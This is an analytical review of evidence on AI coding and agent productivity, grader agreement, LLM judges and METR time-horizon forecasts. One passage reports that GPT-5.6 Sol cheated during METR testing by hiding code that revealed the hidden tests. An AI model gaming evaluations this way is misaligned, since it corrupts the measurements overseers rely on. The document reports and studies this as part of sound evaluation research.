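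Two newer studies suggest that reviewing has become the bottleneck. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, applied difference-in-differences to 718 companies. Coding agents increased the amount of code engineers produced, but reviews took longer and drew more comments, and more changes needed revision. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed more than 100,000 developers and estimate that three generations of AI tools together raised commits by 180%. Software releases rose by only 20% (Quartz, 2026). App stores gained new apps, but Demirer and colleagues found no increase in overall app use.

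### Developers with and without AI

A randomised trial can avoid the problem of who chooses to use AI. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush et al., 2025) reports one that METR ran with 16 developers, who had worked on their projects for five years on average. The developers listed 246 real tasks of about two hours each, and METR randomly chose the tasks on which they could use AI. When they could use AI, most used Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

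Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed, with a 95% confidence interval from 2% to 39%. The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut their time by 20%.

One proposed explanation is that the AI's output looked useful but needed repair. The developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. Three-quarters said they read every line of AI-written code, and 56% said they often had to make major changes to it. One reported wasting at least an hour on an issue before discarding the AI's work. This explanation is consistent with METR's review of 15 changes by an agent running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, none of which was ready to merge.

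Screen recordings labelled by METR show that developers spent about 9% of their time on AI-allowed tasks reviewing and cleaning up the AI's output. If such a task takes 1.19 times as long as it would without AI, removing that 9% brings it down to 1.08. By this rough estimate, this work could account for a little over half of the slowdown. The true share could be larger, because METR labelled repeated prompting and debugging separately, or smaller, because developers read and correct their own code too.

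The trial can't establish the link. METR randomised access to AI, not the quality of what the AI produced, so the effect of repair can't be separated from the effects of everything else that differed. Becker and colleagues found evidence for five causes of the slowdown, including the developers' misplaced optimism and their deep knowledge of their own projects, which left less for the AI to contribute. Nobody ran the rejected suggestions through a benchmark's tests either. Some may have been working code in the wrong style, but others were probably wrong, and only the first kind would show that work that passes tests needs repair.

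The finished work was not clearly worse when AI was allowed. Developers spent an average of 15 minutes on revisions after review with AI allowed and 9 minutes without it, but the difference could be due to chance, and METR judged the pull requests to be similar in quality. If the AI's drafts were worse, the developers had mostly fixed them before review.

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reported in February that tasks took 18% less time with AI for the ten developers who returned from the first trial, and 4% less for the 47 new ones. Both confidence intervals extend to a 9% slowdown.

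METR considers these figures unreliable because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% said they had held back some tasks to avoid doing them without AI, and one finished none of the tasks on which AI was forbidden. The pay had also fallen from $150 to $50 an hour. The missing tasks were probably the ones where AI helps most, so METR thinks the true speed-up was larger. Some developers also said that the quality of their finished work, such as how many tests they wrote, depended on whether they had used AI, so in those cases the trial compared the times taken to produce work of different quality.

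Surveys are no substitute for measuring AI's effect on people's work. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, the typical respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. METR's staff, who know how badly developers in the first trial misjudged AI's effect, gave lower estimates of AI's value than any other group.

A newer study design avoids asking anyone to work without AI. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants were randomly assigned either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6 and had eight hours to make the same program run faster. Those with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. The pilot shows that the newer model helped more, but not how either model compares with no AI. Success was measured by the program's running time, so the pilot doesn't show whether the code was good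 in other ways.

### Why the studies seem to disagree

The Cursor study by He and colleagues and METR's first trial examined the same tool at about the same time, but the Cursor study found a brief speedup and METR found a slowdown. They measured different things, and a developer can add more lines of code without getting more done. In METR's trial, developers wrote 47% more code relative to the expected length of the task when they could use AI, although this difference wasn't statistically significant. The projects also differed. The typical project in the Cursor study had three contributors and 51 stars, while those in METR's trial averaged 23,000 stars and over a million lines of code. An agent is more useful to someone starting a small program than to someone who already knows a large one well.

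Of these studies, the first trial gives the strongest evidence about cause, because tasks were randomly assigned to be done with or without AI. Its result applies to 16 experts using tools from early 2025. The second trial lost part of this advantage when developers began to hold back tasks they were unwilling to do by hand. Randomisation then made the comparison fair only among the remaining tasks. The same self-selection affects the GitHub records.

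The field studies are better for detecting problems that take months to appear or that affect a whole project, which a two-hour task can't reveal. The lasting rise in complexity after adopting Cursor is the best evidence here of a hidden drawback, since it comes from hundreds of projects and held up in several subgroups. But the GitHub records and the Cursor study end in 2025, so they can't show how large that drawback is with current agents. A trial that assigned tasks at random and then tracked the merged code for a year would combine the strengths of both kinds of study, provided that enough developers agreed to do half of their work without AI.

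## How far the measures of quality agree

Tests, maintainers, LLM judges and clients can give different results for the level of quality (how much of an agent's work is good), the ranking of agents, or individual pieces of work. Suppose tests pass 70% of agent A's code changes and 60% of agent B's, while maintainers accept 40% and 30%. The levels differ, but A ranks first on both measures. An LLM judge might also accept 40% of A's changes, but mostly different ones from those the maintainers accept.

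Someone choosing between two agents only needs a measure that ranks them correctly. A manager estimating how much work an agent can take over needs the score itself to be accurate, and a developer about to ship a patch needs a correct verdict on that patch.

### Raw agreement, kappa and rank correlation

Raw agreement is the share of cases on which two graders give the same mark. It can be high even if neither grader looks at the work. If two reviewers each accept 80% of changes at random, both will accept 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% and both will reject 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%, so they will agree on 68%.

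Cohen's kappa corrects for this. Jacob Cohen, who also calculated the cost of splitting scales in two, defined it as

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 0 when graders agree only as often as chance predicts and 1 when they always agree. Suppose the two reviewers still accept 80% each but agree on 84 of 100 changes. They both accept 72, both reject 12 and disagree on 16. Chance agreement is 68%, so kappa is (0.84 − 0.68)/(1 − 0.68) = 0.5. If each reviewer accepted only half of the changes, chance agreement would be 50%, and the same 84% agreement would give a kappa of 0.68.

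When nearly all the work gets the same mark, a few disagreements can lower kappa sharply. Kappa also measures only how consistently reviewers agree, so two reviewers who share a bias can have a high kappa even when their marks are wrong.

Spearman's rank correlation compares two rankings. It is 1 when they are identical, −1 when one is the reverse of the other, and around 0 when they are unrelated. For n agents without ties, where d is the difference between an agent's two ranks,

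ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

The Remote Labor Index (Mazeika et al.) ranks agents by Elo, which reflects evaluators' preferences between agents' deliverables, and also totals the prices of the projects each agent completed.

| Agent | Rank by Elo | Rank by dollars earned | d² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manus | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Grok 4 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| ChatGPT agent | 3 | 5 | 4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
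| GPT-5 | 5 | 3 | 4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6 | 6 | 0 |

The last column adds up to 16, so ρ = 1 − 96/210 = 0.54. Two unrelated rankings of six agents would match at least this well about 15% of the time. Most of the disagreement is probably noise, because each agent's earnings come from only two to six projects. For example, Grok 4 completed five projects and earned $858, while GPT-5 completed four that happened to be worth $1,180.

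### People judging the same work

When two professionals compared the same pair of deliverables in GDPval, they agreed 71% of the time. Patwardhan and colleagues count a tie as half a win, so a judge who prefers the model's work half agrees with one who calls a tie. Someone who called every comparison a tie would therefore score at least 50% agreement. The researchers say they did not use kappa in its usual form because of this scale.

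The Remote Labor Index reports much higher agreement, 94.4%, on whether a client would accept an agent's work. But evaluators rejected nearly everything, so chance alone would produce most of that figure. The six agents' automation rates averaged under 2%, and two evaluators who each accepted a random 2% of deliverables would agree 96% of the time. The real evaluators disagreed on 5.6% of cases, so they must have accepted more work individually than by majority vote. The published figures imply that each evaluator accepted roughly 3% to 5% of deliverables. At those rates, chance agreement is 91% to 93% and kappa is about 0.15 to 0.35. When one evaluator accepted a deliverable, a second would have accepted it about 20% to 40% of the time.

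The finding that agents failed almost every project is still secure, because evaluators overwhelmingly agreed on the failures. It is much less certain which few projects the agents completed. Mazeika and colleagues knew of this risk and audited every deliverable that evaluators had marked as successful.

When two evaluators instead judged which of two agents' deliverables was closer to acceptable, with ties allowed, they gave the same answer 56.9% of the time. They chose opposite deliverables in only 5.9% of cases. In the remaining 37.2%, one chose a deliverable and the other called a tie. GDPval counts such cases as half agreement. Counted that way, agreement here rises to 75.5%, above GDPval's 71%. The apparent gap between the two benchmarks on this kind of question comes from how they count ties.

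Experts agree more on simpler tasks with a clear goal. Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues (2025), in *AgentRewardBench*, had experts decide whether agents had completed tasks on websites, such as finding a phone in classified advertisements and making an offer. Two experts reviewed one agent's runs and agreed on 89.3% of them. The chance and kappa figures below are estimates from the published rates:

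| Question | Raw agreement | Agreement by chance | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval: which deliverable is better? | 71% | About 50% if the work is evenly matched | At most 0.4 |
| Remote Labor Index: would a client accept this? | 94.4% | 91–93% | 0.15–0.35 |
| Remote Labor Index: which deliverable is closer to acceptable? | 56.9% | 33% if all three answers are equally common | 0.35 |
| *AgentRewardBench*: did the agent complete the task? | 89.3% | 51% | 0.8 |

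### Why a broad question gets more agreement

The lopsided results explain only part of why evaluators agree more on accepting or rejecting work than on comparing it. An accept/reject question is also easier when most of the work is far from the threshold. Suppose a client would accept anything that deserves at least 70 out of 100, and evaluators' scores are off by up to 10 points either way. They will all reject a video that deserves 20 and one that deserves 25, but they may well disagree about which is better, because the difference between the two is smaller than their errors can be.

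Broad questions will get harder to answer as agents improve, because more of their work will fall near the threshold for acceptance. Mazeika and colleagues expect agreement to drop as deliverables become more complex, and suggest using more experienced evaluators and giving them more time. Their evaluators averaged 11.4 minutes per accept/reject decision, while GDPval's judges spent over an hour on each comparison. The 94.4% agreement rate dates from 2025, so it may not apply to the more successful agents of 2026.

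Researchers can also raise agreement by choosing which cases to keep. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked experienced AI safety researchers to score research proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6. At first, one researcher's preference between two proposals matched another's only 53% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance. After the researchers discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores, their strong preferences matched those of researchers outside the pair 68% of the time. Baig and colleagues then kept only the 92 pairs of proposals whose scores differed by at least two points out of five, which raised estimated agreement to 77%.

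So the 77% applies to clear cases, not to safety proposals in general. It is also a conservative estimate, because different people could have scored the two proposals in a pair. On the 50 pairs where a single other researcher had scored both, agreement was 83%.

The discussion transcripts show two sources of disagreement. Sometimes a researcher had misread a proposal, an error that discussion can correct. In other cases the researchers disagreed about whether a technique would work. More careful reading won't settle these disagreements, and a benchmark that drops such cases leaves out some of the hardest judgements in research.

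### Automated graders compared with people

GDPval's automated grader, which runs on GPT-5, agreed with human experts 66% of the time, five points less than the experts agreed with each other. The real difference is probably larger, because errors in the experts' own judgements hide part of it. Suppose every comparison has a right answer, ignore ties, and assume that graders make independent errors. If each expert is right with probability q, two experts agree with probability

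q² + (1 − q)²

which equals 0.708, the unrounded figure, when q is about 0.82. A grader that is right with probability g agrees with an expert with probability qg + (1 − q)(1 − g). For this to equal 0.657, g must be about 0.74. The five-point gap in agreement then means a gap of about eight points in accuracy.

Random errors largely cancel out in an average, so a mediocre grader can still estimate a model's overall win rate. But a bias that favours some models doesn't cancel out, and it can change their ranking however many comparisons the grader makes. Patwardhan and colleagues found that their grader agreed less with experts on work by capable OpenAI models, which they link to evidence that models often favour their own output.

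Both the grader and the experts agreed more often on weak models, whose work is easier to tell from a professional's. Chance agreement is also higher for these models, because judges nearly always prefer the professional's work.

### Grading web agents

*AgentRewardBench* shows how a grader's errors change a success rate. Lù and colleagues collected 1,302 runs by four agents from five web benchmarks. They compared experts' verdicts with those of the benchmarks' own rule-based programs and of 12 LLM judges. Two numbers describe each grader. Precision is the share of the runs it passes that really succeeded, and recall is the share of the real successes that it passes. Dividing one by the other shows how far its success rate is off:

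reported success rate / true success rate = recall / precision

The rule-based graders had a precision of 83.8% and a recall of 55.9%, so they reported about two-thirds of the true success rate. In one task, an agent had to name the closest national park to the largest city in Maine. It answered with a full sentence naming Acadia National Park and failed, because the rule accepted only the name. This is the opposite of the usual problem in SWE-bench, where weak tests pass wrong patches.

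The most precise LLM judge, which ran on GPT-4o, had a precision of 69.8% and a recall of 83.1%. It therefore reported a success rate about 19% too high, and three in ten of the runs it passed had failed. The judges tended to accept what the agents wrote as true. In one run, a user asked an agent to buy the cheapest cereal with a character on the box. The agent put the right box in the cart and stopped, but the judge described the cereal as purchased.

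A grader can report the correct success rate and still be nearly useless for judging single runs. Suppose an agent succeeds in 40 of 100 runs, and a grader passes 40 runs, of which only 20 succeeded. The reported success rate of 40% is correct because precision and recall are equal, at 50% each. But half of the passes are wrong, and kappa is only 0.17.

The rankings shifted as well. The table gives success rates on WebArena, a set of tasks on six kinds of website, and on VisualWebArena, whose tasks involve images:

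| Agent | WebArena: experts | WebArena: rules | WebArena: GPT-4o judge | VisualWebArena: experts | VisualWebArena: rules | VisualWebArena: GPT-4o judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 55.1% | 30.8% | 64.1% | 28.3% | 23.9% | 34.8% |
| GPT-4o | 42.3% | 25.6% | 50.0% | 35.9% | 17.4% | 47.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 33.3% | 29.5% | 52.6% | 21.7% | 17.4% | 34.8% |

On WebArena, experts scored GPT-4o nine points higher than Qwen2.5-VL, but the rules and the automatic judge both scored Qwen2.5-VL higher. The rules were too strict and the judge too lenient, so averaging their scores might make them more accurate, but Qwen2.5-VL would still be ahead. On VisualWebArena, the judge ranked GPT-4o first, as the experts did, while the rules ranked Claude first.

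All three methods graded the same runs, so lucky or unlucky attempts can't explain these differences. The rules understated Claude's success rate on WebArena by 24 percentage points, but Qwen2.5-VL's by only four. This may be because some agents' answers match the expected wording more closely than others', though Lù and colleagues didn't test this.

Judges were even worse at detecting side effects, such as unnecessary purchases. When a judge running on GPT-4o mini reported a side effect, it was right only about 7% of the time. A judge that is adequate for assessing task success may therefore be useless for checking an agent's conduct.

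These judges are one to two years old, and newer models make fewer of the simple mistakes. But judging finished work is still hard for them. In the 2026 tests of the Remote Labor Index, for example, the automated judge was too lenient.

### Models judging research proposals

On TASTE's 92 pairs, the best model, Claude Fable 5, chose the researchers' preferred proposal 60% of the time. This is well below the researchers' 77% and hard to distinguish from guessing. Random guessing would score between about 40% and 60% on 92 pairs in 19 out of 20 attempts, and the top score among many models is more likely to be high by luck. Baig and colleagues found that almost all the other models scored within two standard deviations of chance.

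Sarah Wang reran the TASTE benchmark in November 2026 with newer models (*GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE...*). Two scored near chance and one scored below it, which shows that models that lead on other benchmarks have no clear advantage on this one. A score slightly below chance doesn't show that a model has worse judgement than its predecessors, because a random guesser scores below 50% about half the time.

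A systematic error may explain the low scores. Fable 5 was right on 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. If the 92 pairs include those 74, it was right on only about four of the other 18, in which both proposals answered the same question. Baig and colleagues found some evidence that models judging such pairs give too much weight to how well a proposal answers the question. A consistent error like this could push a score below chance, and better instructions might correct it.

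One commenter on the forum LessWrong estimated that the researchers in *TASTE* spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, and objected that the model used little reasoning and had no web search. If the commenter is right, the benchmark compares first impressions of the proposals.

Agreement with experts is only one way to measure research judgement. *TasteVal* (2026) instead scores judgement about experiments by their results, and on that measure the best model beat human experts. The two findings don't conflict, because predicting what colleagues will like and choosing experiments that work are different skills.

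### Whether good qualities go together

Even perfect graders would disagree if they measured different qualities. The measures rise and fall together when the agents being compared differ widely in overall ability, because a very weak agent tends to be bad at everything. Among agents of similar ability, the score on one measure may be a poor guide to the score on another.

In *Done, But Not Sure*, Chen, Fang and colleagues (2026) tested 20 models that controlled a simulated robot in a house. Each model had to complete tasks such as turning on a lamp, then correctly report that it had finished. It received only the view from the robot's camera, with no confirmation that an action had worked. The researchers recorded how often each model completed the task in the simulation, and how often it both completed the task and reported the result correctly.

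Ranked by these two measures, the ten models they analysed most closely have a rank correlation of 0.67. Gemini 3.1 Pro came first on both. But four models that completed between 39% and 42% of the tasks ranged from 17% to 37% once the report had to be correct:

| Model | Task completed | Completed and correctly reported |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 42.0% | 36.2% |
| Doubao-Seed-1.8 | 40.4% | 37.1% |
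| InternVL3.5-38B | 39.9% | 17.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 39.2% | 18.9% |

InternVL often reached the goal, such as turning on a lamp, but kept acting until it ran out of steps, apparently without detecting that the task was complete. A version of Qwen3-VL-32B that reasons before acting completed fewer tasks than the ordinary version (30.7%) but finished and reported more of them correctly (26.4%).

Other pairs of qualities vary in how closely they are linked:

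- **Success and rule-keeping.** Both have improved in newer models on τ-bench, but counting broken rules still reversed the order of Mistral-Large-3 and Kimi-K2-Thinking on the retail tasks.
- **Success and code quality.** The link looks weak. In METR's first study, formatting faults were about as common in changes that passed the tests as in those that failed.
- **Success and efficiency.** These can go together. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that once a leading model works out the rules of one of the benchmark's unfamiliar environments, it generally needs no more actions than a person. This was a surprise to ARC Prize, which had expected models to need much more trial and error. In Sierra's customer service tests, however, models of similar accuracy differed greatly in speed.
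- **Accuracy and appearance.** In GDPval, GPT-5 was strongest on accuracy and did better on plain text, while Claude Opus 4.1 was strongest on appearance and did better on slides, spreadsheets and PDFs.

Presentation is an especially risky guide to quality because reviewers see it first. *IdeaTaste* (2026) had experts compare research proposals by AI models with papers that people published in 2026, without knowing which were which. The models' proposals came closest to the published papers in presentation and fell furthest behind in how likely they were to succeed. A reader who takes good presentation as a sign of a good idea will therefore overrate the models' proposals.

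Users can also be dissatisfied with a capable model. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026), Mowshowitz describes GPT-6.2 Astra as able to solve extremely hard problems but poor at working out what its user wants, and reports that most feedback on it was negative. The article collects opinions informally, and annoyed users may be more likely to comment, so it gives no estimate of how many users were dissatisfied.

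### Partial credit and finished tasks

Graded scores keep information that a pass/fail mark discards, but they can make work look more complete than it is. BEHAVIOR 2026, a benchmark of simulated household tasks for robots, gives partial credit for each part of the goal that a robot achieves. A robot asked to clear a table might get 0.9 for putting away nine of ten plates, even though the table still isn't clear.

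*Toward the Era of Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026) describes a system that averaged 0.64 on this scale over 100 tasks but fully completed only 45.4% of its runs. A completed run scores 1, so the runs that fell short must have averaged about 0.34. A task's average score doesn't show whether it had many half-finished runs or a mixture of complete runs and near-total failures. Among the 34 tasks with high partial-credit scores, five were fully completed in 40% of runs or fewer.

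The average score is higher than the full success rate, but both measures rank the same version of the system as better. Adding a component that diagnoses and corrects failures raised the average score from 0.60 to 0.64 and the full success rate from 40.6% to 45.4%.

Whether partial credit or the full completion rate is more useful depends on who finishes the job. If someone is home to put away the last plate, a robot that does nine-tenths of the work is still useful. A robot that works alone overnight has to finish, and some omissions, such as failing to close the freezer door, undo all the earlier work. Partial credit also treats the remaining part as no harder than the rest, when it may be the one thing the robot can't do. Reporting both figures avoids most of these misunderstandings.

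### What usability research found

Researchers in human-computer interaction have also long disputed how far measures of quality agree. They usually divide a program's usability into effectiveness (whether people achieve their goals), efficiency (how much time or effort they spend) and satisfaction (how they feel about using it). If these rose and fell together, a tester could measure one and infer the others.

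Frøkjær, Hertzum and Hornbæk (2000), in *Measuring Usability*, asked 87 people to solve 20 information retrieval tasks about programming problems. The time people took was almost uncorrelated with the quality of their solutions. The researchers also checked 19 experiments on complex tasks from three years of a leading conference, and 11 of them had measured only one or two of the three aspects of usability (effectiveness, efficiency and satisfaction). They recommended measuring all three unless research in the field shows that one can stand in for another.

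Hornbæk and Law (2007) reached a similar conclusion in *Meta-Analysis of Correlations Among Usability Measures*, using raw data from 73 studies. Sauro and Lewis (2009), in *Correlations among Prototypical Usability Metrics*, found much stronger links in data from 90 usability tests:

| Study | What it correlated | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Hornbæk and Law | Effectiveness and efficiency | 0.25 |
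| Hornbæk and Law | Efficiency and satisfaction | 0.20 |
| Hornbæk and Law | Effectiveness and satisfaction | 0.16 |
| Sauro and Lewis | Common measures, all taken for each task | 0.44 to 0.60 |
| Sauro and Lewis | The same measures with satisfaction rated once for the whole test | 0.16 to 0.24 |

The last two rows explain much of the dispute. Someone who struggles with a task takes longer, makes more errors and is annoyed immediately afterwards, so measures taken for that task are correlated. A questionnaire at the end of the session blends good and bad experiences, so its result can't closely match any single task. The choice of measures matters too. Sauro and Lewis used standard ones, such as completion, time and errors, while Hornbæk and Law used a much wider range and found that more complex measures had weaker correlations.

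Speed and success may go together across one agent's runs, because the agent keeps trying when it is stuck and failed runs take longer. Across different agents, the correlation may reverse, because the most successful agents may spend more time checking their work. Researchers who report that two qualities go together therefore have to specify whether they compared runs, tasks or agents.

Hornbæk and Law also found that people's perceptions of something were generally unrelated to objective measures of it. The developers in METR's study fit this pattern, since they believed that AI had saved them time when it had slowed them down.

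### Telling noise from a real difference

Unreliable measurements make any correlation look weaker than it is. If two measures have reliabilities R₁ and R₂, then

observed correlation = true correlation × √(R₁R₂)

If both measures in Hornbæk and Law's strongest result had a reliability of 0.7, the observed correlation of 0.25 would imply a true correlation of about 0.35. Measurement error of this size would hide part of the link between effectiveness and efficiency, but the two would still be largely distinct. Few studies of agents report the reliability of their quality measures, so a weak correlation could mean either that two qualities are separate or that one of the measures is unreliable.

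More data helps to distinguish the two, because random disagreement shrinks in an average as judgements accumulate. A model's win rate over 1,980 GDPval comparisons is therefore fairly dependable, even though any single verdict is doubtful. The Remote Labor Index's ranking by earnings and the differences between models on TASTE are based on too few cases to show more than noise.

A baseline can also help show whether two measures of quality reflect different standards. METR's golden baseline accounted for only part of the gap between test results and maintainers' judgments, which suggests that these two do.

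The clearest evidence that completing a task and recognising that it is complete are separate abilities comes from Chen and colleagues, who gave their models feedback on whether each action had worked. The models completed more tasks in almost every case, but final reports improved only for models whose reports had already tended to match what they had achieved. The models' reporting habits also stayed much the same when Chen and colleagues repeated runs or reworded the instructions. A developer who makes a model better at completing tasks therefore can't assume that it will also get better at recognising when they are complete.

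## What the quality gap means for capability forecasts

A forecaster who extrapolates rising success rates also assumes something about the quality of the work that passes. If people would accept the same share of passing work every year, the forecast only predicts capabilities too soon. If that share is falling, the error grows with time. Many such forecasts rely on METR's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes skilled humans, that an agent has a 50% chance of completing successfully. A modest change in what counts as success can shift this number a lot.

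### How METR fits a time horizon

METR first needs to know how long each task takes a person. According to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR pays professionals in software, machine learning or cybersecurity to attempt most of the tasks and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. The geometric mean of one hour and four hours, for example, is two hours. An agent then attempts each task six times. An automated grader marks the runs, and people check any that look like cheating.

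METR then fits a logistic curve, which falls from near 100% on very short tasks to near 0% on very long ones. One way to write it is

ln(p / (1 − p)) = b × log₂(T / t)

where p is the chance of a pass on a task that takes a person time t, and T is the time horizon. The left side is the log-odds of a pass, and b is how much the log-odds fall each time the task doubles in length. When t equals T, the right side is 0 and p is 50%. An agent with a horizon of 50 minutes and a slope of 0.6 passes about 65% of 25-minute tasks and 35% of 100-minute ones.

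A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it has a 50% chance of success overall, but its chance is rarely 50% on every task of that length. GPT-5's horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

### The same agents under a stricter standard

If people would accept 60% of an agent's passing work, however long the task, the agent has to pass 83% of the time (0.5/0.6) for half of all its work to be acceptable. That is odds of 5 to 1, which have a natural logarithm of 1.61. With a slope of 0.6, the agent reaches those odds on tasks 2.7 doublings (1.61/0.6) shorter than its horizon. A horizon of 50 minutes is therefore divided by 6.4, which leaves about 8 minutes.

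| Share of passing work that is acceptable | Pass rate needed for 50% acceptance | What a 50-minute horizon becomes |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 56% | 39 minutes |
| 80% | 63% | 28 minutes |
| 70% | 71% | 17 minutes |
| 60% | 83% | 8 minutes |
| 55% | 91% | 3.5 minutes |
| 50% or less | 100% or more | No horizon |

The slope is only illustrative. With a steeper one of 0.9, the 60% standard would cut the horizon to about 14 minutes.

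In an appendix to its study of maintainers' decisions, METR made this comparison with real data. It fitted one curve to the test results and another to the maintainers' decisions:

| Model | Horizon by automated tests | Horizon by maintainers' decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (original) | 4 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 31 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4 | 35 minutes | 4 minutes |
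| GPT-5 | 39 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50 minutes | 8 minutes |

(A chart in the appendix gives the average difference as 27.5 hours. The figures for the five models show that the unit should be minutes.)

Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon fell from 50 minutes to 8, as in the worked example, but the match is partly a coincidence. The example's 60% acceptance rate is adjusted for the golden baseline, and METR describes no such adjustment for these horizons. Without that adjustment, the same formula would cut an agent's horizon from 50 minutes to about 15 even if its passing work were exactly as good as the human fixes, of which maintainers accepted 68%.

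METR calls the drop in level its most robust finding from this exercise, but the individual figures are uncertain. SWE-bench gives task lengths only as ranges, such as 15 minutes to an hour, and most tasks are similar in length. METR therefore had to extrapolate beyond its data to find the 50% point.

The sixfold drop from 50 minutes to 8 may also exaggerate the loss of ability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed results from 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that every doubling in length makes a task harder by the same amount. Difficulty hardly changed between 2 and 30 minutes but rose steadily outside that range. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Most of the drop from 50 minutes to 8 falls in the range where difficulty hardly changed. Fithian's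 curve may not apply exactly to SWE-bench's tasks, but it is a good reason not to describe Claude Sonnet 4.5 as six times less capable than its test results imply.

### Current horizons and what they leave out

Horizons have grown much longer since those models. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists about 5.9 hours for GPT-5.2 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026. An early version of Claude Mythos Preview then reached at least 16 hours, and METR considered its measurements above that unreliable. In November, METR published an update with much longer tasks, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report in The Information that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week and that horizons are doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

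These numbers are less exact than they look. In January 2026, a main contributor to the original research explained its limits in a note for METR (2026). Claude Opus 4.5's estimated horizon was 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to more than 20 hours. A separate note on modelling choices by METR (2026) estimated that one correction might lower the leading models' horizons by about 30%, though the reduction could be anywhere from zero to 60%.

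Cheating adds to the uncertainty. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected a higher rate of cheating than for any public model it had tested in the same harness. In its intermediate submissions for one task, the model hid code that revealed the hidden tests. The measured horizon depended heavily on how METR detected and scored cheating.

METR also lists several things that a horizon doesn't measure:

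- **How long an agent can work alone.** The hours are a person's. Agents usually finish the tasks they complete several times faster.
- **What an experienced employee could do in that time.** The people METR timed were new to each task, much like a freelancer on the first day.
- **Work outside software and research.** Horizons for using a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter.
- **Quality beyond the automated marks.** METR's tasks have clear instructions and criteria that a program can check, and it found that performance drops substantially when people judge the work as a whole.

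GPT-5 had a time horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes on METR's own tasks, 39 minutes on SWE-bench tasks when tests scored the work, and 2 minutes on the same SWE-bench tasks when maintainers judged it. Forecasters need to specify which of these horizons they are extending.

### A delay or a slower climb

If people accept a constant share of passing work and the slope of the curve stays the same, the horizon for acceptable work remains a fixed fraction of the horizon for passing work. Both horizons then double at the same rate, but the horizon for acceptable work reaches each milestone later.

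A milestone such as tasks that take a person a month (167 working hours) shows the effect on a forecast most clearly. Suppose the horizon for passing work is now 40 hours and doubles every 3.6 months, and the horizon for acceptable work is 6.4 times shorter, as in the worked example. Nobody has measured that ratio for current models.

| What the forecast tracks | Horizon now | Doubling time | Months until month-long tasks |
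|---|---|---|---|
| Passing work | 40 hours | 3.6 months | 7 |
| Acceptable work, constant gap | 6.2 hours | 3.6 months | 17 |
| Acceptable work, widening gap | 6.2 hours | 5 months | 24 |
| Acceptable work, narrowing gap | 6.2 hours | 3 months | 14 |

Here, a constant gap causes a ten-month delay. The same reasoning is behind Joel Becker's remark, quoted in The Decoder, that fast doubling soon makes up even a tenfold shortfall. A tenfold increase takes 3.3 doublings, or about a year at the current pace. A year's delay matters much more for planning next year's budget than for predicting whether such systems will exist by 2035. If the gap widens, the delay grows with every milestone, so it affects distant forecasts most.

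Long-range forecasts are already sensitive to assumptions about the speed of progress. The January note for METR describes a forecasting model by the AI Futures Project in which horizons grow faster than exponentially. The model's date for the first automated coder moves from 2028 to as late as 2050 depending on how much faster each doubling is assumed to be than the last.

### Whether the gap has been widening

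Averaged over its five models, METR found that maintainers' acceptance rose 9.6 percentage points a year more slowly than the success rate. The standard error is 5.5, so a 95% confidence interval runs from about −1 to 20. Other ways of doing the calculation give very different answers:

| Data | How much more slowly acceptance rose (points per year) | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| All five models, adjusted for the golden baseline | 9.6 | 5.5 |
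| Only models that led the field when released | 4.1 | 12.1 |
| All five models, unadjusted | 15.5 | 4.6 |
| scikit-learn only | −12.1 | 10.0 |
| Sphinx only | 21.4 | 7.6 |
| pytest only | 23.7 | 10.5 |

The second row excludes only GPT-5, a late model that wrote poor-quality code, and the estimate falls by more than half. In scikit-learn, the gap appears to have narrowed. METR calls the result weak evidence, which seems right.

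Even if the 9.6 points are real, they don't imply that passing work was getting worse or that forecasts have the wrong slope. Passing changes on the 95 tasks rose from 30 with the oldest model to 63 with the newest, released about 15 months later, or roughly 27 points a year. If maintainers had accepted an adjusted 60% of passing changes throughout, acceptance would have risen about 16 points a year, and the gap would have widened by 11 points a year with no change in quality. METR's estimate is close to this, so its data fit the constant gap in the table above at least as well as the widening one.

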